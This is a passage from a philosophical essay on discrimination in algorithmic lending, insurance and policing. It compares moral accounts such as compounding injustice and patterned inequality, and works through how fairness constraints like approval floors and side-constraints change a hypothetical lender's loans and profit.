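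The argument is weak where it moves from the axiom to the ban. A lender can believe that past discrimination, not race itself, explains why group B defaults more often, and still find that race helps to predict default. It then uses race as evidence, as it might use a district, without denying the axiom. The note's answer is that even a perfect correlation would probably be objectionable, because society, not race, would have produced the trait. But society also produces much of what income predicts, and the note treats inferences from income as far less offensive. The reason given is that income, unlike skin colour, doesn't exist apart from society, but it is hard to see why a borrower should care about that. Hellman's explanation, that history makes racial classification insulting, seems better.

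One difficulty with Hellman's account is that if a wrong depends on what an act expresses, it may disappear when nobody knows about the act. Sahlgren (2020) faces the same problem in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, a thesis that applies Eidelson's theory of disrespect to automated decisions, and accepts that secret algorithmic discrimination may sometimes be morally neutral. This possibility is realistic, because most borrowers never see the model that sets their interest rate. Sahlgren answers that secrecy violates other principles, such as accountability.

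The account also offers little guidance on blind models. A lender that decides by district, for example, hasn't classified anyone by race. Hellman herself thinks neutral rules with unequal effects are much less likely to demean people.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman's later paper, *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), can explain what might be wrong with the blind lender. Hellman imagines Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, even after they leave, so a life insurer that predicted accurately would charge Amy more. She would then suffer financially as well as physically because of what her partner did.

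An actor compounds an injustice, in Hellman's sense, if two conditions hold:

- The actor makes the harm of the earlier injustice worse.
- The actor's reason for acting is the injustice itself or one of its immediate effects.

Hellman chose the word "compound" because it can mean both to mix and to intensify. The insurer mixes its own action with the abuser's, and so takes on some responsibility for the additional harm.

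In Hellman's lending example, Darnell's salary is low because employers have discriminated against him. A lender tries to avoid penalising him for this by replacing salary with credit history, health and marital status. But a low salary can damage a man's credit and his chances of marrying, and there is evidence that the stress of discrimination damages health, so the new variables also reflect the injustice. In the published version of the article, Hellman (2023) stresses that this kind of unfairness gets less attention than inaccurate data, even though better accuracy can't fix it.

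Hellman says only that compounding an injustice counts against an action, and that other reasons can outweigh it. Leaving a partner who is violent because he was abused as a child adds to the harm of that abuse, but Hellman doesn't think anyone has to stay with him. In hiring and lending, she allows that the duty not to compound injustice may help only people who fall just short of the usual standard. In Amy's case, she thinks the duty is strong enough to rule out the higher premium. If 10 of the insurer's 1,000 customers were abused women who each cost it $500 more than average, it could cover the extra cost by charging everyone $5 more. But an insurer that did this alone might lose customers to cheaper rivals, so Hellman thinks a law may be necessary, and many American states have one.

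The duty not to compound injustice applies most clearly to the racial loan price. Young men have no complaint under it about car premiums unless some injustice made them drive badly. Whether it protects someone who has had a heart attack depends on the cause. Someone whose heart disease resulted from years of discrimination would have a claim that someone with a genetic condition lacks, although both are equally ill and an insurer could rarely tell them apart. Hellman leaves open whether we also have a reason to avoid compounding misfortune, which would cover both patients.

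The lender also can't be certain that injustice caused a group's higher risk. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence available, and that the reason against acting on the prediction is weaker when the cause is less certain.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, makes a more serious objection. Suppose a state is deciding which prisoners to release early, and being abused as a child makes people more likely to reoffend. It seems troubling for the state to count a prisoner's childhood abuse against them. But the state might instead use a personality test that measures a tendency to violence, whatever its cause. Abuse that led a prisoner to fail the test would then leave them worse off, even though the state never considered it. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes to anyone else who is equally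 dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for their situation.

Eidelson also describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. If an employer rejects her because of a generalisation about black candidates, the decision doesn't worsen any injustice done to her, but it seems just as objectionable. He suggests that this case and Amy's both trouble us because the decision-maker appears comfortable with an unjust state of affairs and willing to profit from it.

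Hellman can reply that an employer chooses its own criteria and knows that unjust schooling has left some applicants without the skills it wants. That makes the employer partly responsible, but it doesn't show why victims of injustice have a stronger claim than others who are equally badly off. If Eidelson is right, the duty covers lenders that use race or a record of abuse but not those that use income or repayment history. The duty would then help least against blind models, where Hellman's 2008 account is also weakest.

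### Harm to people who are already worse off

In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that a simpler duty explains Hellman's examples. This is a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice.

This fits his general view that no form of discrimination is wrong in itself, and that when discrimination is wrong, it is because of the harm it does. He measures harm using the philosopher Richard Arneson's principle that preventing a loss has more moral value the larger the loss is, the worse the person's life is expected to go, and the more they deserve to avoid it. Charging a struggling borrower an extra $51 is therefore worse than charging a rich one the same amount.

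Critics of harm-based views ask why, on those views, discrimination by race is worse than discrimination by eye colour. Lippert-Rasmussen gives two reasons. Stigma spreads, so treating one black person as inferior also harms others seen as belonging to the same group. Harms also accumulate, because someone a lender turns away because of race is likely to face the same treatment from employers and landlords. Each refusal might do almost no damage alone, so he judges series of acts as a whole.

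On this view, the racial loan price is wrong because it adds to many other disadvantages. The car premium is a small burden on people who aren't especially badly off, although the careful driver doesn't deserve it. The heart attack premium looks worse than it does on the other accounts because it takes money from people who are already ill. How much worse depends on whether they were responsible for their illness and on who would pay instead. If the insurer spread the cost, some of the people paying would be poorer than the patients.

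*Differences That Make a Difference*, by the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch, also rejects the idea that using certain characteristics is wrong in itself. Hinsch argues that a rule is wrong when it imposes unreasonable burdens on people, whatever characteristic it uses.

One objection is that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. A landlord might reject a tenant because of her race, and she might then find a better flat for less money. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that such refusals do harm collectively, but the tenant seems to have a complaint about her own treatment. The view could also permit setting prices by race if this benefited other badly off people enough. Eidelson also doubts that concern for the worst off would lead to rules against discrimination. An employer might do more for them by hiring whoever is most productive and giving away the extra profit, since the worst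 off rarely come close to qualifying for the job.

Eidelson's own proposal concerns how inequality is distributed across society. When disadvantage follows race, employers have a reason to treat race as a signal, poverty becomes concentrated in particular neighbourhoods and families, and stigma makes other people less willing to help. A society with as much inequality but no racial pattern would avoid much of this harm. Accurate selection reproduces the pattern, because people who have had fewer opportunities tend to have worse prospects. Imperfect prediction makes the pattern worse, because promising members of a disadvantaged group tend to look less promising than they are. In the example of the lender with two districts, imperfect prediction widens the gap from nine points to 60.

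On this account, the refused applicant may have no personal complaint. Eidelson says the case for reducing the inequality would be equally strong if the same pattern had come about innocently. But the case depends on whether an intervention works. If the lender approved everyone in district 2, it would lend to 800 members of group B, and 200 of them would default. Eidelson discusses a bank whose additional borrowers end up in foreclosure or bankruptcy, worse off than if they had never borrowed. Relaxing its criteria could then set back the group as a whole, and the concern about patterns would be a reason to keep the original criteria, despite the larger gap in approvals.

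### Gendler's dilemma

If a group actually has a higher rate of some bad outcome, ignoring that difference may seem irrational. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that, as long as crime rates differ between racial groups, a perfectly rational person will treat their members differently. A society structured by race therefore appears to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

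Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, deny that rationality requires this. In their example, you read a reliable study of 500 women who work at universities, 30% of them academics and 70% administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at your local university. Gendler's view implies that you should be 70% confident that she is an administrative assistant, although this could lead you to talk down to her.

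Babic and Johnson King reply that your estimate also depends on where you started. In the standard way of modelling such beliefs, your starting view is equivalent to having already met a certain number of academics and assistants:

estimate = (academics imagined + academics observed) / (all women imagined + all women observed)

Starting with no preference for any answer is like having already met one academic and one assistant. The study adds 150 academics and 350 assistants, so your estimate of the share who are academics is 151 / 502, or 30%. But the rules of probability don't determine where you start. Someone who thinks it is worse to mistake an academic for an assistant than the reverse can reasonably start with a view that leans towards academics, which leads to a higher estimate.

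The same formula limits how much this helps. Starting as if you had met seven academics and three assistants raises the estimate only to 31%. You would have to start with 200 more imaginary academics than assistants to reach 50%. A lender with tens of thousands of repayment records would need a far larger bias to offset them. The reply therefore works best when there is little evidence, as is often the case when one person meets another, and worst for large automated systems.

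Automated systems have another way to avoid this problem, because they can separate a prediction from the decision rule. The lender could accurately record default rates of 9% and 14% but charge everyone in district 1 the same price, collecting about $89 from each borrower who repays. Members of group A would pay about $10 more than before and members of group B about $41 less. The lender would believe nothing false and would still cover its costs, so it would be irrational only if its sole aim were to match each borrower's price to their risk. People find this separation harder, since their beliefs can affect their behaviour without their noticing. That is a good reason to take Gendler's worry seriously for loan officers and police officers, but the worry is a weaker objection to constraining a lending model.

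### The case for profiling

The most careful defence of acting on racial statistics concerns policing. In *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser define profiling as any action that police initiate because of someone's race, ethnicity or national origin and not merely their behaviour. They assume that members of some racial groups are more likely to commit certain crimes, and that stopping or searching them more often prevents more crime than other measures with the same cost and disruption. If either assumption is false, they say, profiling is unjustified and there is no moral question left to settle.

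Risse and Zeckhauser argue that, when both conditions hold, the benefits of profiling can outweigh the harms, and profiling can then be neither unfair nor a violation of anyone's rights. They focus on the hardest case, police stopping drivers on highways to look for drugs. Searching for a particular suspect or screening passengers at an airport is easier to defend, because the threat is more immediate or people can expect the search. They distinguish profiling from police abuse and from using race more than the statistics justify. They think someone can support profiling and still favour far-reaching measures against racial inequality.

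This argument deserves a serious answer because crime victims also have claims, and many belong to the groups that police would stop more often. But it offers little support to lenders or employers. Risse and Zeckhauser decline to extend it to employment, because security is a public good and police often must decide quickly or deal with large numbers of people. Banks have time to gather more information about each applicant.

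Critics first dispute the factual assumptions behind profiling. Risse and Zeckhauser themselves cite a 2003 newspaper report that Massachusetts police were more likely to search the cars of black and Hispanic drivers, but that white drivers were more likely to face drug charges after a search. They add that if white drivers were in fact more likely to carry drugs, profiling should target them.

*Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) questions whether past crime rates justify predictions about future ones. Copper will keep expanding when heated because of physical laws, but a pattern involving race depends on social conditions that can change, and people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them. On this account, nobody is justified in projecting such a pattern into the future until they can explain it. The explanation may show that profiling reinforces the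 conditions that produced the statistics. The same reasoning permits affirmative action, which also relies on racial statistics but tries to change the conditions behind them. The objection is stronger against permanent policies than against short-term forecasts, since an unexplained pattern can still be stable enough to predict next year's loan defaults.

Critics and defenders of profiling also disagree about which harms to count. Defenders argue that critics blame profiling for harms that come from racism in general. Elmo Randolph, a black dentist in New Jersey, said that state troopers had stopped him more than 50 times between 1991 and 2000, asking whether he had drugs or weapons, without ever giving him a ticket. Risse and Zeckhauser class such cases as police abuse. But a policy that selects people by race will tend to stop the same innocent people repeatedly, and if harms accumulate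 as Lippert-Rasmussen describes, even 50 polite stops could do serious damage.

### Which objections are absolute

These accounts support constraints of very different strength:

| Objection | Strength | Does it depend on how the inequality arose? |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespect for autonomy | Wrong in itself, but avoidable by giving weight to the person's own record | No |
| Demeaning treatment | Close to a prohibition | Indirectly, because history affects what the treatment expresses |
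| Racial equality axiom | Prohibition with narrow exceptions, for race only | No |
| Compounding injustice | Weighty reason that others can outweigh | Yes |
| Harm to the worse off | Reason that grows with the harm | Only if people deserve their position |
| Patterned inequality | Reason that holds only if intervening helps | No |

Eidelson (2015) argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for someone as a person.

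The objections that come closest to an absolute prohibition concern the open use of race, and a lender can satisfy them by leaving race out of its model and its prices. They don't apply to the nine-point gap that would remain with perfect records, because a lender with perfect records would judge people only by whether they will repay. Someone who objects to that gap has to argue that compounded injustice, harm to the worse off or patterned inequality outweighs the cost of making loans that the lender knows will default.

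## What it means to set the ethical constraint first

Suppose the lender with two districts accepts one of these arguments and concludes that it ought to approve more members of group B. It must then turn that conclusion into an instruction for its software, and different instructions lead to different loans. Some instructions treat fairness as one more thing to weigh against profit. Only those that limit what the lender may do in pursuit of profit count as ethical constraints.

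Let a and b be the percentages of groups A and B that the lender approves. With its original model, a = 80 and b = 20, and the lender earns $100,000. Assume for now that the lender can see which group each applicant belongs to.

### Five kinds of instruction

The lender could treat fairness as a second goal:

maximise profit and minimise |a − b|

No decision rule gives the lender both the highest profit and the smallest gap. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. For the lender, the frontier is a straight line from a profit of $100,000 with a 60-point gap to a profit of $70,000 with no gap, and someone still has to choose a point on it.

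A penalty makes that choice by setting an exchange rate in advance:

maximise profit − λ × |a − b|

Here λ is in dollars per percentage point. Closing the gap by one point means lending to 10 more members of group B in district 2, at an average loss of $50 each, or $500 in total. The lender therefore leaves the gap alone if λ is $400 and closes it completely if λ is $600.

A minimum floor limits the choice of rules instead of changing the goal:

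maximise profit, subject to a ≥ 50 and b ≥ 50

The lender now needs 500 borrowers from group B. It already lends to the 200 in district 1, so it has to approve 300 of the 800 in district 2. This costs $15,000 and leaves $85,000. If the constraint is a = b instead, the lender approves 80% of each group and keeps $70,000. It could also equalise the rates by refusing members of group A, but that would cost more, because the lender earns $100 from each of them.

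Lexical priority ranks goals the way a dictionary ranks letters, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. John Rawls ranked basic liberties above economic gains in this way. For the lender, it might look like this:

first maximise the smaller of a and b; then, among the rules that tie, maximise profit

The lender would approve everyone and earn $50,000. Unlike a floor, this instruction sets no level that counts as enough. If 35% of borrowers in district 2 defaulted, the lender would still have to approve them all and would lose $50,000.

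Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) introduced the term "side-constraint" for a limit on what an agent may do, as opposed to a result that the agent should bring about. Suppose it is wrong to refuse people loans because they belong to group B, and that by doing this to 10 applicants the lender could somehow stop a rival from doing it to 1,000. Someone whose goal is to minimise such refusals would go ahead. Someone who accepts a side-constraint would not, because it applies to the lender's own conduct. Nozick left open whether such constraints still hold when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe. As an optimisation problem:

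maximise profit, using only rules that treat any two applicants alike if they differ only in their group

The original blind model already satisfies this, so it costs nothing and leaves the 60-point gap in place.

| Instruction | Group A approved | Group B approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $400 per point | 80% | 20% | $100,000 |
| Penalty of $600 per point | 80% | 80% | $70,000 |
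| Floor of 50% | 80% | 50% | $85,000 |
| Equal approval rates | 80% | 80% | $70,000 |
| Lexical priority for the lower rate | 100% | 100% | $50,000 |
| Side-constraint against using group | 80% | 20% | $100,000 |

The floor and the side-constraint are both constraints in the mathematical sense, since each rules out some decision rules, but they are morally quite different. The floor concerns the resulting pattern of loans, and the lender can meet it by treating applicants differently according to their group, which the side-constraint forbids.

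### The shadow price

The shadow price of a constraint is the amount of profit that the lender loses when the constraint tightens by one unit. For a floor f between 20% and 80%, the most the lender can earn is:

best profit = $100,000 − $500 × (f − 20)

Each extra point of approval for group B therefore costs $500. The shadow price is zero when the floor is below 20%, because the lender meets it anyway. It is $1,000 when the floor is above 80%, because the lender also has to approve members of group A in district 2. *SCALES* (2022) reports a similar curve for a system that learns under a limit on how much gender may affect the benefit people receive. The system's expected returns fell as the limit approached zero.

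The constraint costs more if the lender can't see group membership. To approve 50% of group B, the lender then has to hold a lottery open to everyone in district 2. A 37.5% chance of winning adds 300 borrowers from group B and 75 from group A. Those 375 loans lose $18,750, reducing profit to $81,250, so each percentage point added to group B's approval rate now costs $625. The difference is greater if approval rates must be equal. Because the groups live in the two districts in different proportions, a lender that can't see group membership can equalise the rates only by giving both districts the same chance of approval. The most profitable way to do that is to approve everyone, which leaves a profit of $50,000, compared with $70,000 if the lender can see group membership.

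A side-constraint that doesn't hinder the decision-maker's goal by itself can thus make another requirement hinder it more. Wilms and Heitz explain this with a general proof that when a fairness measure compares the average effects of decisions on groups, the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's goal use a separate cut-off for each group. They also give an example in which a training method produced separate cut-offs without access to the protected attribute, so hiding the attribute doesn't guarantee the same cut-off for every group.

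An economist might object that a constraint is only a trade-off in disguise, since a lender that accepts the 50% floor is in effect paying $500 for a point of approval. At any one moment there is something to this. In many optimisation problems, a penalty equal to the shadow price leads to the same decision as the constraint. (With the lender's numbers it leads to a tie, because at exactly $500 per point every gap from 0 to 60 is equally good.)

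A penalty and a floor lead to different decisions when circumstances change. Suppose the lender's loss on a default rises from $800 to $880. A loan in district 2 then loses $70 on average, and each percentage point of approval costs $700. A lender with a penalty of $600 per point, which used to close the gap, now stops lending to group B in district 2. A lender with a 50% floor makes the same 300 loans as before and loses $21,000 on them instead of $15,000. Setting the constraint first means that the lender should still calculate the cost of complying, but complies whatever the cost is.

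Few people would keep a floor whatever it cost. Whoever sets it could name in advance a very high cost at which it no longer applies. The floor would then be less rigid but still protected from ordinary changes in profit.

### What a constraint leaves undecided

A constraint gives no guidance once the decision-maker has satisfied it. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the example of a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a new tower. The most profitable plan usually includes the minimum number required. Similarly, the lender approves exactly 50% of group B and has no reason to approve more.

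Their alternative is to swap the goal and the constraint. A city can hire private bus companies that maximise profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, or it can run a public service that maximises access within a budget. Both approaches take account of access and money but can lead to very different bus routes. A public lender that maximised approvals, subject only to covering its costs, would approve all 2,000 applicants and still have $50,000 left, but 250 of the 1,000 borrowers in district 2 would default.

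Some values, such as safety, work better as limits on the pursuit of another goal than as goals themselves. Laufer and colleagues point out that a car company that cared about safety above all would build a car that never moved. Fairness in lending may also work better as a limit, since a bank exists to make loans that people repay.

### Appeals, warrants and refusing to predict

An ethical constraint that mentions no groups or rates could give everyone the system turns down the right to have a person reconsider the decision. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that many of the worst failures of automated decisions come from the lack of such protections. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal led the prime minister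 and the cabinet to resign in 2021. Organisations resist appeals because hearing them takes staff, and they often automated to save on staff.

An appeal can cost the lender money or make it money. Suppose the lender hasn't bought the rent records that identify the safer half of district 2, where the default risk is 12%. Applicants can bring their own records to an appeal, which costs the lender $50 to hear. If only the 500 people with good records appeal, the lender spends $25,000 on hearings and earns $40,000 on new loans. If all 1,000 appeal, it spends $50,000 to earn the same $40,000, so it loses $10,000. If applicants have a right to appeal, the lender has to hear their appeals in both cases.

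Criminal justice already has many constraints of this kind. Police would find more evidence if they could search any house, but in many countries they usually need a warrant from a judge. Defendants have a right to a lawyer, who may get a guilty client acquitted, and a right not to incriminate themselves. These rules seem to sacrifice some predictive power for justice, and people who accept them can't consistently object to an ethical constraint merely because it makes predictions less accurate.

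Critics of the comparison reply that these rules have good consequences. A defence lawyer exposes weak evidence, which probably makes verdicts more accurate overall, and warrants spare innocent people from searches. This may well be the best justification for the rules. But an officer who feels sure that a search would succeed still needs a warrant, even if the officer is right. We can therefore justify a rule by its consequences without letting people recalculate them in each case. To get a warrant, police must give reasons for a particular search, but they don't have to search two neighbourhoods at equal rates. The comparison therefore supports a right to an explanation or an appeal more directly than it supports an approval floor.

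The most restrictive option is to refuse to predict at all. Narayanan asks whether it would be just for courts to use the COMPAS risk score if it had no racial disparities. Some legal scholars would still object, however low its error rates, because jailing people for crimes they haven't committed fails to respect them as responsible agents who could choose not to offend.

The consequences may also favour refusal. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short jail stay is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. In hiring, employers may lose almost nothing by refusing. Journalists found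 that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the same recording.

A court can stop using a prediction tool and still make predictions. A judge who ignores the risk score but detains defendants who seem dangerous is still predicting, perhaps less accurately. To honour the objection to prediction, a court would have to stop detaining people because they seem dangerous.

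### Weighing the consequences directly

In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Goel and Nyarko use diabetes screening to show how constraints can harm the people they are meant to protect. Screening takes time and money, and earlier research suggests patients typically benefit from it if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. The researchers estimated this risk for 18,000 American adults and examined what happens when a clinic must satisfy one of three common constraints.

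| Policy | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone above 1.5% | 76% screened | 93% screened |
| Ignore race and ethnicity | About 9% screened at a net cost to them | Nearly 14% miss a useful screening |
| Equal screening rates | Threshold falls to about 1% | Threshold rises to about 2.5% |
| Equal shares of diabetics missed | Threshold falls to 0.9% | Threshold rises to 2.5% |

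For example, a model that ignores race gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, so the clinic wouldn't screen them. The actual rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%. The same model gives a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, when the true figure is 1.3%, so the clinic would test them unnecessarily.

This example is powerful, but it depends on two features of screening: the 1.5% threshold already gives each patient the decision that is best for that patient, and the country can afford to screen everyone who would benefit. Any constraint that changes a decision must therefore make that patient worse off on average, without helping anybody else. The lender's 20% threshold, by contrast, maximises the lender's profit. When a floor forces the lender to approve someone above that threshold, the lender loses money,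 but the borrower may gain.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would compare those gains and losses directly. They accept that someone could defend a constraint as an end in itself. A doctor, for instance, might think it wrong to base treatment on race, or fear that doing so encourages false beliefs about biological differences. But if a constraint is only a means to better outcomes, they see no reason to keep it where it makes outcomes worse. In an abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel recommends treating people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available, and says this policy often works well. It would leave the lender's original 60-point gap in place.

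A consequentialist doesn't have to accept this gap. Each loan to a member of group B in district 2 costs the lender $50, so a consequentialist would ask whether it does at least $50 worth of good for everyone else. All the applicants there have the same risk, so if the answer is the same for each of them, the lender should approve either all 800 or none, which makes a 50% floor look arbitrary.

I think the best reply is that the lender itself would have to estimate how much good its loans do for other people, and it earns more if it finds that they do little. An outsider can check an approval rate much more easily than an estimate of social benefit. So even people who care only about consequences might want a profit-seeking lender to follow a fixed rule, while trusting a public clinic to use its judgement.

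### Levelling down

A developer can make two groups equal by treating the better-off group worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down, and illustrates it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among black patients than white ones. Its developers can flag more black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms would be unacceptable, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients. More white patients will then have undetected cancer, and no black patient will be better off.

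This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality requirement. The predictions they can change with the least loss of accuracy are the ones the model is least sure of, since many of those are wrong anyway, and both groups contain such cases. So the most accurate way to close a gap is often to raise one group's results and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. Developers often report only the size of the gap between groups, which hides the losses to the group whose results were lowered.

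The lender would level down if loans in district 2 were riskier. With a default rate of 35% there, each loan would lose $150, more than the $100 the lender earns on a loan in district 1. The cheapest way to equalise approval rates would then be to refuse 600 creditworthy members of group A. Both groups would have an approval rate of 20%, and nobody in group B would have gained a loan.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, which require developers to bring every group up to an acceptable level, so they gain nothing by lowering any group's rate. They tested this on the standard Adult dataset by raising the minimum share of each group that had to receive a positive decision. The disadvantaged group's share rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together.

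They acknowledge that, for the same degree of equality, minimum rates usually cost more accuracy than ordinary equality constraints. The riskier version of the lender example shows the same thing in dollars:

| Requirement | Group A approved | Group B approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 20% | 20% | $40,000 |
| Floor of 50% | 80% | 50% | $55,000 |
| Floor of 80% | 80% | 80% | $10,000 |

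A 50% floor costs less than requiring equality here, but it leaves a 30-point gap. Using a floor to close that gap would eliminate nearly all the profit.

Levelling down isn't always wrong. An employer that can hold only 50 interviews can't give more of them to one group without giving fewer to another, but at least the first group benefits. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, as part of an effort to extend marriage to same-sex couples. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, had earlier closed all its swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them. Both places treated everyone equally by withdrawing a benefit, so they would score the same on a measure of equality, even though Jackson acted to avoid sharing the benefit.

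### Meeting the metric and missing the point

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to this, because each one is a crude stand-in for a moral idea.

In one example, a group has a higher risk of a deadly disease because injustice has left its members without access to good food. Someone who wants to correct for this injustice might require the same share of each group to get a positive diagnosis. But that would mean diagnosing fewer members of the disadvantaged group and withholding preventive treatment from people who need it. This requirement might work for allocating job interviews, which every applicant wants, but it fails here because a diagnosis helps only people who would otherwise get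 the disease.

Loans raise the same problem, because a default can harm the borrower. When the lender approves 80% of each group, 80 members of group A and 170 members of group B default, so equal approval rates lead to unequal results for borrowers.

Wilms and Heitz's method allows for this by assigning a value to each combination of decision and outcome. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays it and −h to one who defaults. In district 2, where a quarter of borrowers default, the average value of a loan is:

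0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × h

This is positive only if h is less than 3. If a default harms a borrower more than three times as much as a repaid loan helps one, the approval floor makes the borrowers it adds worse off on average. Whoever sets the floor therefore needs an estimate of h, which the lender's accounts don't contain.

How the lender meets the metric also matters. Weerts and colleagues discuss the complaint that separate cut-offs hold groups to different standards. It is weaker if managers underrate one group, since a lower cut-off for that group can then correct for the bias. But the correction has to match the size of the bias, and software that only searches for equal rates has no information about how large the bias is.

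They also object to lotteries, because two identical people can receive different decisions and neither gets a reason. The lender in district 2 has no information that separates its applicants, so it can't avoid this if it approves only some of them. A lottery is harder to defend when it overrides real differences between people. Weerts and colleagues warn that the method they examine doesn't limit the range of scores for which chance can decide the outcome, so it could in principle decide every case in a group at random.

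These objections don't count against every constraint, but they do mean that whoever sets one should state its moral purpose along with its number, so that people can notice when meeting the number doesn't serve the purpose.

### Institutions instead of metrics

Narayanan goes further and says people should never use fairness metrics as constraints. A gap in error rates can be a sign that something is wrong with a system, but closing the gap may not fix the cause. On this view, calling an algorithm fair or unfair is a category error, because what affects people is the whole institution that uses it.

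Research on Kentucky courts found that white defendants benefited more than black defendants after the state introduced risk scores. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less, and not because the scores were biased. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for black and white defendants. Nobody could have predicted or corrected the overall disparity by adjusting the model's error rates.

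This is a good reason to set constraints on institutions. The lender's floor already applies to its final approvals rather than its model's predictions, and a right to appeal applies to the institution almost by definition. But Narayanan's ban on metrics as constraints seems too strong. If a lender has a history of shutting out group B, a floor on its approval rate may be the only commitment that outsiders can easily verify, even though it is crude.

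Narayanan's more serious challenge is to the idea of fixing values first. He draws on Charles Lindblom, a scholar of public administration who argued in 1959 that officials can't state in the abstract how much they value one thing against another. People who prefer liberty to security in one case may not do so in another, where they would have to give up more security. They find out what they value by comparing specific policies. Someone who commits to a 50% floor before knowing what they must give up to meet it might reject it after seeing the results.

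The lender can meet this challenge by working out the profit and the number of defaults at each possible floor, showing those figures to the people who will choose, and fixing the floor only afterwards. The floor still comes first in the sense that it is set before the final optimisation, and the lender can't abandon it whenever a loan looks unprofitable. The people who chose it can review it on a set date, in light of what has happened to borrowers. If they reopened the question every time the floor became expensive, they would be trading it off against profit again.

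### Who may set the commitment

If nobody sets a constraint, the system still embodies a moral choice. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that uses software to find the cheapest textiles and ends up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula gives no weight to the workers' safety, and the formula alone doesn't show whether its designers forgot about the workers or ignored them on purpose. Narayanan describes a larger shift of this kind in organ transplants, where he says algorithms have put maximising benefits ahead of other values, such as what different patients deserve, without much public debate.

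The choice often falls to the engineers who build the model. Weerts and colleagues doubt that these engineers have the moral authority to decide what is a just distribution of benefits and burdens, and suggest that they should at least publish their moral reasoning. Publishing it lets others object but gives them no power to change the decision. Company directors have a clearer right to decide how a company spends its money, but they answer mainly to investors. Laufer and colleagues point out that a board with union representatives might choose different goals from one without them.

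Asking the public is possible, but the public disagrees. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 144 Americans about a hypothetical city that has $10,000 to spend on rides to court. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The city could get 730 additional people to court if it gave about 30% of the rides to black residents, or 710 if it gave them half. The more equal allocation therefore leads to 20 more missed appearances, about one per percentage point, and missing a court date can lead to jail. Only 19% of respondents chose the allocation with the most appearances. The most popular choice was to match black residents' share of the population, and many respondents wanted to give them more than half of the rides. The average answer was 55%, but respondents disagreed too much for that to be a consensus.

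Narayanan thinks that democratic politics, including public debate outside elections, is the right place to settle such questions. In 2016, Amazon chose where to offer free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Scholars can devise a fairness definition to support almost any view of how far Amazon should go to correct this, but Narayanan argues that no definition will last if the public rejects it. He adds that redistribution is unpopular in the United States and that supporters of algorithmic fairness have mostly avoided the slow work of changing people's minds.

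If these constraints are left to politics, the minorities they often protect can be outvoted. A majority that has never been refused a loan because of its race may underestimate how much that matters. This is a reason to give the people affected a strong voice, and perhaps to put some protections beyond the reach of an ordinary majority, as constitutions do with the right to a lawyer. Leaving the decision to the lender wouldn't solve the problem, because the lender could announce a floor of 20% and meet it without making any extra loans.

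## What constraints cost in the short run and who pays

A 50% floor on approvals in group B costs the lender with two districts $15,000 of its $100,000 profit. If its rivals faced the same floor, the lender could pass this cost on by charging each borrower who repays about $13 more. The floor would also hurt some of the people it is meant to help, since 75 of the 300 extra borrowers would default.

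A constraint can reduce the decision-maker's profit or accuracy, raise prices for other people or leave them fewer places, and harm the people it is meant to help. An estimate of lost accuracy alone is little help in identifying who is worse off.

### How a ban changes who borrows

jefftk considers a ban on using some attribute Q that goes with a higher risk of default. If the same people kept borrowing, the ban would simply move money from people without Q to people with it. But people with Q now face a lower price, so more of them borrow, and lenders have to raise the common price to cover the extra defaults. The higher price may also drive away people without Q, which pushes it up again. Economists call this adverse selection. When everyone pays the same price, the offer appeals most to the people who are likely to cost the firm most.

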